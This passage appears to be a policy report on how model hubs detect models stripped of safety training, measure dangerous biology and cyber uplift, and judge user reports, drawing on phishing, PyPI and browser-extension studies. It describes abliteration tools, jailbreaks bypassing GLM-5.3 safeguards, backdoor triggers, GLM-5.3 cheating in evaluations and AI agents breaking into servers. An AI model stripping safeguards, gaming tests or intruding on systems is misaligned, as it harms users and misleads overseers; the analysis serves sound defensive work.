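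A broader survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), linked 12,360 Hugging Face repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026 to the removal of safeguards. Only 3,471 held original altered models. Another 8,164 held compressed copies that run on home computers, and the rest held harmful datasets or blends of several models. 10a Labs sorted the repositories with GPT-5 and did not check its decisions against a person's, so the error rate is unknown.

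Much of the recent growth followed the release of Heretic in late 2025, a free program that automates the removal of safety training. Uploaders produced about 89 original altered models a month before the release and about 338 a month afterwards.

### A GLM-5.3 version that Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face's content policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, according to the clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy's rules on hacking do not mention refusals. Hugging Face can remove prohibited content or suspend the account, and the uploader can appeal, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

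In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. The uploader had marketed it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, to anyone who accepted certain conditions. A different uploader's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was also available, and its creators claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

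There appears to be no public evidence that a user report led to the removal. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that Hugging Face does not restrict such models in advance and intervenes only when users report them, which would mean that someone reported this one. But they cite the content policy, not a record of cases, and staff could have found the model themselves. If a report did open a public discussion, that discussion may have disappeared with the model's page.

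Reports have led to action elsewhere on the site. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, told the owner of a Space (a small web application on the hub) that the company had flagged it after "a private report". Staff had confirmed the complaint by looking in the application's gallery, where they found content that broke the rules. In a similar notice to another owner, no-mad cited "several reports" about what people were uploading. A model that answers everything is harder to judge than a gallery, because whether it breaks the policy depends on what somebody designed it to do.

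### Why a missing refusal does not settle the case

If a user reports that a model wrote malicious code on request, the host can repeat the request to check whether the model refuses. But the model's compliance does not show whether the uploader meant it for criminals, security testers or people who dislike being refused. The host has to look for evidence of purpose elsewhere, such as in the model's name, description or training data.

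This makes the policy easy to avoid. An uploader could delete "for offensive cyber" from a model's name and publish the same weights. A user who tested both versions would see no difference, but only the original's stated purpose would break the rules.

The ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code may not get around this problem because, read broadly, it could also cover many models that nobody has altered. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts.

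Lin and colleagues treat uploading any uncensored model as a breach of the policy. Stokel-Walker reads the policy more narrowly, pointing out that someone who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for an attack. The narrower reading fits the words "designed to" better and would explain why Hugging Face leaves most of these models up, but not why the ones openly advertised for attacks stayed up.

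People disagree about whether a hub should distribute such models at all. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but Woodward thinks handing out finished models to everyone is different. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives some anecdotal evidence of misuse, including a claim by a user of a pro-ISIS chat room to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI. According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, believes that the benefits do not outweigh the risks and that developers lose control of a model once they release it.

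Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, replies that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". He told NPR that a few large companies should not decide what everyone else may ask, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". The head of one AI security company told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Woodward accepts that they are useful for defence.

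After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, according to ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) urges other companies to prepare this option in advance. The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that refuses less, but weaker evidence that they need an abliterated model, since neither account describes the replacement as one.

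Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

A model's licence can settle some cases without any finding about purpose. Google's terms for its Gemma models forbid "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters", so a report that someone has removed a Gemma model's refusals is directly relevant. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) removed the refusals from several companies' models to study how well the removal worked. It published most of the modified models but withheld its versions of Gemma 2, because it could not say that the licence allowed sharing them. It still found someone else's copy of Gemma 2 with its refusals removed on Hugging Face in November 2026.

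Removing a model may also achieve little. On average, other uploaders had made 2.4 compressed copies of each original that 10a Labs found, and these stay online when the original is removed. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. However, three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. A host would reduce the supply more effectively by acting against those accounts than by waiting for a report on each model.

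### Models without a warning label

A search for "uncensored" misses any model whose uploader does not use the word. Testing every model instead would be slow. Lin and colleagues put the number of language models on Hugging Face at 700,000 in June 2024 and allowed at least 10 minutes to install each one, so installation alone would take at least 13 years on one machine. They call this infeasible, which is true for a university team, but a host with 100 machines could install them all in about seven weeks at that rate.

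The researchers instead looked at the model and data each model came from. A model's page often names these, even if it has no information about safeguards. One model, for example, had the word "Toxic" in its name. Its page didn't say whether the model would refuse anything, but it did list a training dataset known to contain harmful content. When the researchers tested the model, it gave a harmful response to 92.73% of their requests.

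To identify uncensored models at scale, the researchers built a graph linking each model or dataset to those it came from. They labelled 1,218 uncensored models and 171 datasets by hand or from existing information, then trained a program to spread those labels along the links. It classified 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored. The researchers checked 84 of those 11,598 at random and confirmed that all 84 were uncensored.

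The program was correct in all 84 cases checked, so its true precision is probably at least 96%. The check did not measure sensitivity, because it included no models that the program had classified as safe. An uploader can also avoid detection by leaving the original model and the training data off the page.

The total also includes models that never had safeguards, because Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks them. Their most popular example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads. Its maker released it without any moderation, so a user report that its safety training had been removed would be false.

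Some uploaders may not know that their models have lost safety training. *SafeTune* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which further training on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, made models comply with harmful requests more often. A company that trains a model to answer questions about insurance could therefore weaken its refusals by accident and honestly describe it as an insurance model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines this risk in 14 small models from Hugging Face, only some of which have safety notes on their pages. The researchers chose the models by hand from popular families, so the sample cannot show how common the problem is across the site.

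### Measuring the refusal rate

A host can test a suspect model by sending it a fixed set of harmful requests and sending the same set to the original. A second language model reads each answer and records whether it is a refusal. The host then calculates:

loss of refusals = original's refusal rate − suspect's refusal rate

Suppose there are 200 requests. The original model refuses 184, or 92%, and the suspect model refuses 12, or 6%. The refusal rate has fallen by 86 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. If the suspect model refused 150, the fall would be 17 points. That is still too large for chance to explain, but it could be a side effect of ordinary training. The test cannot show whether anyone intended the change.

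A host needs to compare the suspect model's refusal rate with the original's, because a low rate may have nothing to do with the uploader. If the original refuses 10% of the requests and the suspect refuses 6%, the uploader has changed little, and the original was already answering most of them. The host also needs to test both models with the same chat template and system prompt, since either can affect how often a model refuses.

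Automatic scoring makes mistakes because a model may open with an apology and then answer in full, or agree to help and then produce nonsense. Lin and colleagues therefore scored how harmful the answers were as well as how often the model responded, using both GPT-4 and Llama 3 as graders. For the "Toxic" model, the two graders' average scores were 4.84 and 4.87. Their agreement is reassuring, though both graders could make the same mistakes.

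The choice of requests also affects the result. *SafeTune* reports that audits of published models found different results on different safety tests, even within one family of models, and concludes that a single test is an unreliable summary. Figures for openly uncensored models vary too. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The uploader of the abliterated GLM-5.3 that stayed on Hugging Face claimed a refusal rate of 7.5%. Anthropic's researchers found that, once they had removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. These tests used different requests, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models, but they show that a model labelled "uncensored" can be anything from fairly to completely compliant.

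A single user's report is a much smaller sample. The original model in the example answers 8% of harmful requests, so one alarming answer could easily come from an unaltered model. The user may also have put the request inside a story that would have gotten an answer from the original too. If the report includes the exact prompt, the host can send it to both models and compare their answers within minutes.

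User reports are more useful for deciding what to test. A host that cannot run 200 requests on every new upload could run them on each model that a user reports, and a false report would waste only some computing time. Users also ask about things that a fixed set of test requests leaves out. If a model refuses requests in English but answers the same ones in Swahili, an English test will miss the problem, but a Swahili speaker may find it on the first day. If an uploader has trained a model to refuse the questions in a well-known public test, complaints about its answers to other questions could reveal this.

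Users of online services may be best placed to find an unlabelled model, because a hub's tests do not show which model a company is running behind its website. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that used uncensored models. Many sold erotic role-play or uncensored chat, so their customers probably knew what they were getting. Someone using an ordinary homework helper would not expect an uncensored model, but would probably report it first to the company that had chosen it.

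## Capabilities that help people cause serious harm

A user can find out that a model has lost its safety training by sending it a few harmful requests, but can't measure how much the model increases people's ability to cause harm (its uplift) this way. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and each user sees only one side of that comparison.

In a 2025 trial, 69% of novices with AI models managed to keep human cells alive in a dish, compared with 55% of those who had only the internet. If the models caused nobody to fail, about four in five of the people who succeeded with them would have succeeded anyway. A novice who succeeds with a model cannot know whether they would have succeeded without it.

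According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a proper comparison requires researchers to decide which people they are worried about, what those people could find without the model, how to score their work and how large a difference matters. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A user who reports a single alarming answer provides none of this information.

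### Who could report it

A novice who asks how to grow a pathogen cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Both sound equally confident, and often the only way to check is to try the method. Experts could tell them apart but have little reason to ask, since they already know the answer or can get it from colleagues and manuals.

People with some training, but less than experts, may be better judges of how much a model helps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. A student halfway through a biology degree might therefore recognise a useful answer, but would still have to guess how much they could have learned from a search engine.

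The people who gain most from a dangerous capability have the least reason to report it. Someone planning an attack will keep quiet about a model that helps. Honest users may keep quiet too. A security tester whose model writes a working attack program may not report it, because the model is useful and the host might restrict it.

A company that runs its own service can look for misuse without waiting for user reports. After discovering that spies had used its model in a large hacking campaign, Anthropic expanded its detection systems and developed better classifiers to flag malicious activity. A hub cannot do this for downloaded models, because people run them on their own machines, where the hub can't see the conversations.

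### Novices at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long coding or design task, either with models or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

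The models dated from the first half of 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants working without models could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect equal to a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer.

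Models helped on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a virology design problem, people scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Both groups had been given the published paper that described the method, so neither had to find it. The result shows how much uplift depends on what people start with.

The study has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. Some of the biology novices also had experience testing language models.

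Participants also judged their own answers poorly. When they were 100% confident, people with models scored only about 45%, and people without them scored about 35%. If each person with a model had reported such an answer as proof that a model could teach dangerous biology, more than half of the reported answers would have been wrong.

Participants may also have misjudged how the models helped them. They most often named explaining concepts (35%) and finding information (25%) as the most useful help, while only 12% named detecting errors. But when Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the written responses, major corrections were 37 percentage points more common with AI help, with a wide uncertainty range of 6 to 67 points. If the estimate is roughly right, a participant reporting on the model would probably have praised its explanation and left out the decisive correction.

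Zhang and colleagues also looked for complaints about safeguards, and 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, so this does not show that they all found it easy.

### Novices in the laboratory

Answering a question correctly is easier than making an experiment work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory skills in 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience with them. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked alone on tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

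The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were turned off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

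However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results suggested a modest benefit from using models. On cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and this difference was significant. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis planned after the trial and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible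 range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. If a host had asked these people about uplift, their answers would have reflected frustration with their own tools, and the most worried answers might have come from people who had no model.

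Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or think of the right follow-up questions. For example, models often produced incorrect sequences for the DNA task. Alternatively, people may not have learned to use the models effectively, although those who used them more did no better on cell culture.

The two trials measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal with on-screen problems and perhaps a little with lab work. Neither result necessarily holds for the stronger models of late 2026.

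### Good instructions without measurable uplift

Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, ran a larger exercise on planning attacks with all four kinds of weapon. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, they recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with an unreleased model and another with ordinary internet search. A third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second.

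This design separates two kinds of uplift: a model might help someone write a plan from scratch or improve an existing one. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group had written them.

By one measure, expert-quality instructions appeared across the domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A chemist could therefore have correctly reported that the model gave expert-level instructions, yet been wrong to infer that it helped more than public tools would. There may still have been some improvement in the other domains, since a study can fail to confirm a small effect.

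Zhang and colleagues review earlier trials, including two by Anthropic in which groups with a Claude model scored 2.53 and 1.70 times as well as groups without one. They note that earlier studies of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Even so, the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 before the public had used it. In an earlier trial with 15 teams, the research organisation RAND had found no significant difference between the plans of teams using models from 2023 and those of teams using only the internet. The measured uplift depends on the model, so a host cannot rely on an old trial to clear a new upload.

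### Scores against specialists

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers more often test the model by itself. In one such test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, each question lists several statements, and the person or model must choose all the true ones and none of the false ones. Zhang and colleagues' tests of this type had between 4 and 10 statements per question. Someone guessing at random would get a question with 4 statements right about once in 16 tries, and one with 10 about once in 1,000.

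The experts in their study scored 31.0%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. Novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, and the models alone averaged 41.1%. By November 2026, scores had risen further. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares several recent models on the same test, and all of them beat the experts, scoring from 48.3% to 61%.

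A host could use such a test to learn that a newly uploaded model answers hard questions about pathogens better than specialists do. No user report could establish this, because the comparison requires many questions with known answers and experts who have tried the same questions. The host can also run the test before anyone has misused the model. But Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write these questions in technical language, which a novice might not know how to use. A high score is therefore a reason to run a trial, but it does not by itself measure uplift.

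*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to practical work. It tested AI agents on three tasks that need both biology and programming, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. The researchers also ran code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a robot in a real laboratory, and the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences in three experiments. If robots can do the physical work, the gap that Hong and colleagues found between performance on a computer and in the laboratory may shrink.

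The Beam report also includes a small uplift trial that compared the new model with Kimi K3, an existing one, and found no statistically significant difference. A small trial can't settle the matter, but this kind of comparison is useful to a host because removing a new model will protect hardly anyone if people can already download another that helps just as much.

### GLM-5.3 and known browser flaws

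Computer attacks are easier to measure than laboratory skills because a program either breaks in or doesn't. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model whose safeguards they had easily bypassed. They also tested whether it could write exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to make it do something its makers did not intend.

GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts, Stokel-Walker reported. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successes in 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and had given access only to selected defenders. If both models had the same number of attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

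Someone who asked GLM-5.3 for one such exploit would probably see it fail. At the average success rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 73% chance of producing at least one working exploit. Two users could therefore honestly submit opposite reports about whether the model can write browser exploits. Neither could say how often it succeeds, and almost nobody outside Anthropic's programme could have compared it with Mythos Preview.

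The 12% figure measures what the model can do, and a host would still need to ask how much the model adds to what a person can do. Someone who could never write a browser exploit would benefit substantially from going from almost no chance of success to one in eight, while an experienced attacker might mainly save time. The flaws were also already known, so people who had installed the latest updates may have been safe from many of them.

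Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and has an interest in showing that open models are risky. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in an assessment published on 17 September.

Tests can also mislead. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes evaluations by the company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate tests. An evaluator can check the record of what a model did before accepting its score, but a user who sees only the right answer might report an ability the model doesn't have.

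The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of public cases is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. However, attackers do not announce which model they used, and victims may never find out, so it is only weak evidence that smaller attacks haven't happened.

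### Whether specialists notice first

Tests cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test. A specialist who uses models every day might notice a new ability before testers do. Suppose a security researcher has tried for a year to get models to find a certain kind of flaw, and a new version finds it. The earlier failures are a rough substitute for a comparison group, so a report that described them would be much more useful than one that contained only the alarming answer.

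This is more likely in computer security than in biology. A security researcher can often run an exploit and see within minutes whether it works, and has legitimate reasons to try. A biologist might need weeks in a laboratory to check a model's instructions, and would rarely have a good reason to check the dangerous ones.

Security specialists can respond quickly to a new model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had each evaluated it by 25 June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI completed its own assessment on 8 July and found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits.

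Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, gave the first warning about the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August, Z.ai announced the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Semgrep tested the model the same day. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai must have expected some of this capability, because it had trained the model on finding vulnerabilities.

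These cases support part of the argument for specialists. Outside experts were faster than the government, and companies such as Semgrep have a commercial reason to publish, which helps with the incentive problem. But Semgrep relied on its own benchmark rather than impressions from daily work, and it published its results instead of reporting them to a host. There appears to be no public case in which a biologist's ordinary use of a model gave the first sign of a dangerous capability.

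Specialists can also put what they know into tests that others can repeat, so their expertise can help assess models they don't have time to use themselves. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench, which measures how well models develop exploits. Anthropic worked with them to test Mythos Preview.

Repeated testing can also give hosts some warning before open models gain new capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. This put it 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A specialist using GLM-5.2 might have noticed the improvement but could not have measured how much the gap had shrunk. A hub that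 knows the gap can expect downloadable models to have today's closed capabilities within months, and prepare for them.

Bounties could give specialists a reason to report dangerous capabilities they notice, but the existing ones mostly don't pay for such reports. The biological and chemical programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic reward jailbreaks instead. For example, OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5 offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions the company had chosen in advance. The bounty therefore tested OpenAI's safeguards against dangers it already knew about. Confidentiality agreements also make it hard for the public to learn what participants found.

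Many models on hubs, especially those labelled "uncensored", never refuse requests. Someone who discovers a dangerous ability in one of these models has no jailbreak to sell, because using the ability doesn't require one.

A bounty for new capabilities would need different rules. An engineer at a water company might notice that a new model can diagnose faults in pump-control software that no earlier version could. The engineer could submit the tasks, the earlier failures and the new results without first proving that the model would help an attacker. The host, or a testing institute working with it, could then give the same tasks to other models and to people working without a model. The host would also learn about a field that its tests had left out.

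## Telling true reports from false ones

Almost every model on a hub is clean, so even careful users can send a host many more false reports than true ones. Suppose 5 of a hub's 226,310 repositories are bad, and users flag 60% of the bad ones and 0.1% of the clean ones. The figure of five comes from a scan described in the next section, and the two flagging rates are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
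|---|---|---|
| Bad repositories | 3 | 2 |
| Clean repositories | 226 | 226,079 |

precision = 3 ÷ (3 + 226) ≈ 1.3%

The host would have to investigate about 76 repositories for each bad one it found, even though these users would wrongly report only 1 in every 1,000 clean repositories. Precision is low because only about 1 repository in 45,000 is bad.

A quick second check of the repositories users had flagged would greatly improve precision. If it confirmed 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirmed 5% of the clean ones, an average of 2.7 bad and 11.3 clean repositories would remain. Precision would rise to 19%, and the host would need to look closely at only about five repositories for each bad one.

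No one appears to have measured these rates on a model hub, but researchers have studied how well people report suspicious emails, software packages, browser extensions and medicines.

### Employees who report phishing

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month trial at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 of them at random times during their normal work, and added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious emails.

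About 10% of employees' reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing email reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes.

They also kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months, although 90% of those who used the button reported six emails or fewer. People who were told when they were right went on to report more than people who heard back only when they were wrong.

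On average, 68% of reports were correct, or 79% if spam counts as worth reporting. These averages appear to include the simulated emails, which were always right to report. Employees also reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise. Of these, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so about 18% were dangerous. The 18% figure is probably a better guide for a host, which would not send its users fake hazards.

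Even 18% was good enough because checking the reports took little staff time. An automatic filter examined each reported email first, and staff decided only 689 cases, about 1.5 a day. They overruled the filter 50 times. In the last five months, the reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns, which had sent the company 28,830 emails.

A host could use the refusal test described earlier to check reports of removed safety training. It has no such test for backdoors. An email filter can inspect the same link that the employee saw, but a host may not know what triggered the behaviour in a report.

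Phishing emails are also easier to notice than backdoors because the person who reports one can see it on the screen and has usually not fallen for it. Employees who fell for a simulated email are more like the users of a backdoored model, and only 6% of them reported it immediately. In 13% of the reports on simulated emails, employees said they had opened the link or attachment when they had not.

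Training users to recognise hazards backfired in this study. Half of the participants saw a training page whenever they fell for a simulated phishing email. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, compared with 2,155 in the half that saw no page. The page may have given people a false sense of security, since 43% of those who remembered it said it had made them feel safe. The training was voluntary, so a compulsory course might work better.

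### Malicious packages on PyPI

The Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers publish code for others to install, is probably the closest equivalent to a model hub. Anyone can upload a package, and people create about 700 to 800 new projects a day. In March 2024, PyPI added a button for reporting malware. According to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024), only logged-in users can see the button, which helps prevent abuse, and they have to give a reason and link to the suspicious file or lines of code. Security researchers PyPI trusts can report through a separate programming interface.

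Only a few of the millions of Python programmers regularly report malware to PyPI, and those few send many of the reports. By August 2024, 76 people had reported malware and the new system had received about 1,400 reports in total, according to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024). Three of those people had each sent more than 200 reports, and five others had sent between 10 and 99.

Their reports were easy to check. PyPI resolved more than 90% of issues within 24 hours, and nearly all of those took an administrator less than a minute. It did this with one full-time security employee and some volunteers. In 2025 it processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within four hours (PyPI, 2025).

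PyPI can also quarantine a project, which stops people from installing it without deleting it. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects since August of that year and cleared only one, whose owner had disguised code in violation of the rules and then corrected it. These figures do not measure the precision of the original reports, because an administrator looked at each project before quarantining it.

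PyPI then planned to quarantine projects automatically. Under one proposal, a quarantine would require reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. Reports from ordinary users alone could not trigger one, however many there were.

Requiring two reports can greatly improve precision if the reports are independent. In the example of the 226,310 repositories, suppose that two groups of users each flag 60% of the bad repositories and 0.1% of the clean ones. On average, the two groups would both flag the same 1.8 bad repositories and 0.23 clean ones, for a precision of 89%. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because reports are often not independent, as when two Jane Street entrants both proposed a date as the trigger.

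Two attacks in 2026 were a hard test of PyPI's system. Attackers put code that stole passwords and other credentials into new versions of two widely used packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report about LiteLLM came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI received 13 reports through the button and quarantined LiteLLM 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

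The first report about Telnyx took 1 hour and 45 minutes to arrive. Trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine 1 hour and 57 minutes after that. Automation was therefore no faster than the administrators had been with LiteLLM, perhaps because Telnyx attracted fewer reports at first.

This experience should apply well to malicious code in a model's repository, which a reporter can point to in the same way. It is a poor guide to backdoors in the weights, because there is no suspicious line to link to and an administrator could not confirm the report in a minute. PyPI also advises programmers to wait before installing a new version, for example for three days, so that others have time to find any malware. Waiting to download a model will not help if nobody enters the trigger during that time.

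Some users also misunderstand the risk from a model's code. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions by developers, mostly on GitHub, about the settings that let this code run. Many developers assumed that turning on such a setting only let the model's metadata load. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model. Many did not know which files would run or whether anyone had checked them.

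A developer who believes that no code is running has little reason to blame the model for a strange network connection. The study does not show how common this belief is, because it included only posts about the settings, and people often post when something has gone wrong. It also did not cover backdoors in weights, which are harder to understand than code that runs when a model loads.

### Browser extensions that spy on their users

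A spying browser extension resembles a backdoored model more than a phishing email does. The extension adds the feature the user wanted, such as blocking certain websites, while secretly sending the user's data to someone else.

Aggarwal, Viswanath and colleagues (2016), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, searched the 43,521 extensions in Chrome's official store for ones that spied on users. They shortlisted suspicious extensions, ran them and recorded what the extensions sent over the network. They found 218 that spied, mostly by collecting the address of every page the user visited. These 218 had more than 2.4 million installations in total and a median rating of 4.4 out of 5.

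Users had commented on 103 of the 218 extensions, but only 12 of the 218 had a comment about suspicious behaviour, a sensitivity of about 5.5%. Aggarwal and colleagues searched for words such as "steal" and "malware", so they could have missed complaints in other words, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. They point out that the spying happens in background traffic that a non-expert would struggle to see.

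Some of the extensions had triggers. In 88 of them, a remote server could turn the tracking on and off, and two others waited a set period before they began tracking. A tester who tried one of these while the tracking was off would have seen it behave normally.

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024), a larger study, found that ratings were no better at revealing malware. It compared 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023 with 226,762 that had no known security problem. The median rating among rated extensions was almost exactly 5 in both groups. About 52% of the malicious extensions had no rating, compared with 32% of the others, so a missing rating is only a weak warning. On average, a malicious extension remained in the store for 380 days after its last update.

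Fake reviews could have raised some of the scores. Hsu and colleagues doubt that this was widespread, since about half of the malicious extensions had no reviews. Their sample also leaves out malware that Google never found, which users may have been even less aware of.

These results suggest that likes and download counts are a poor way to judge models on a hub. The coding assistant that leaves out a password check for one payment company could get excellent ratings even from that company's programmers. But ratings mostly record whether people liked a product, and a form that asked specifically about unexpected behaviour might have revealed more than 12 of the 218 spying extensions.

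Hosts can also fail to act on a report that another host has already confirmed. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) found 11 extensions that stayed in Microsoft Edge's store for an average of 551 days after Google had removed them from the Chrome store for malware. These extensions affected almost 134,000 users. Models spread between platforms too, so a hub could probably catch some bad models by checking what other hubs have removed.

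### Bug bounties and AI-written reports

Paying for reports attracts skilled reporters, but also people who hope to be paid for nothing. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, offered a bounty for reports of security flaws. People began using chatbots to write long, plausible reports about flaws that did not exist.

In January 2026, curl received seven submissions within 16 hours, and 20 in the first weeks of the year. None described a real vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. A few described ordinary bugs, and reviewing all the submissions took the maintainers a good while.

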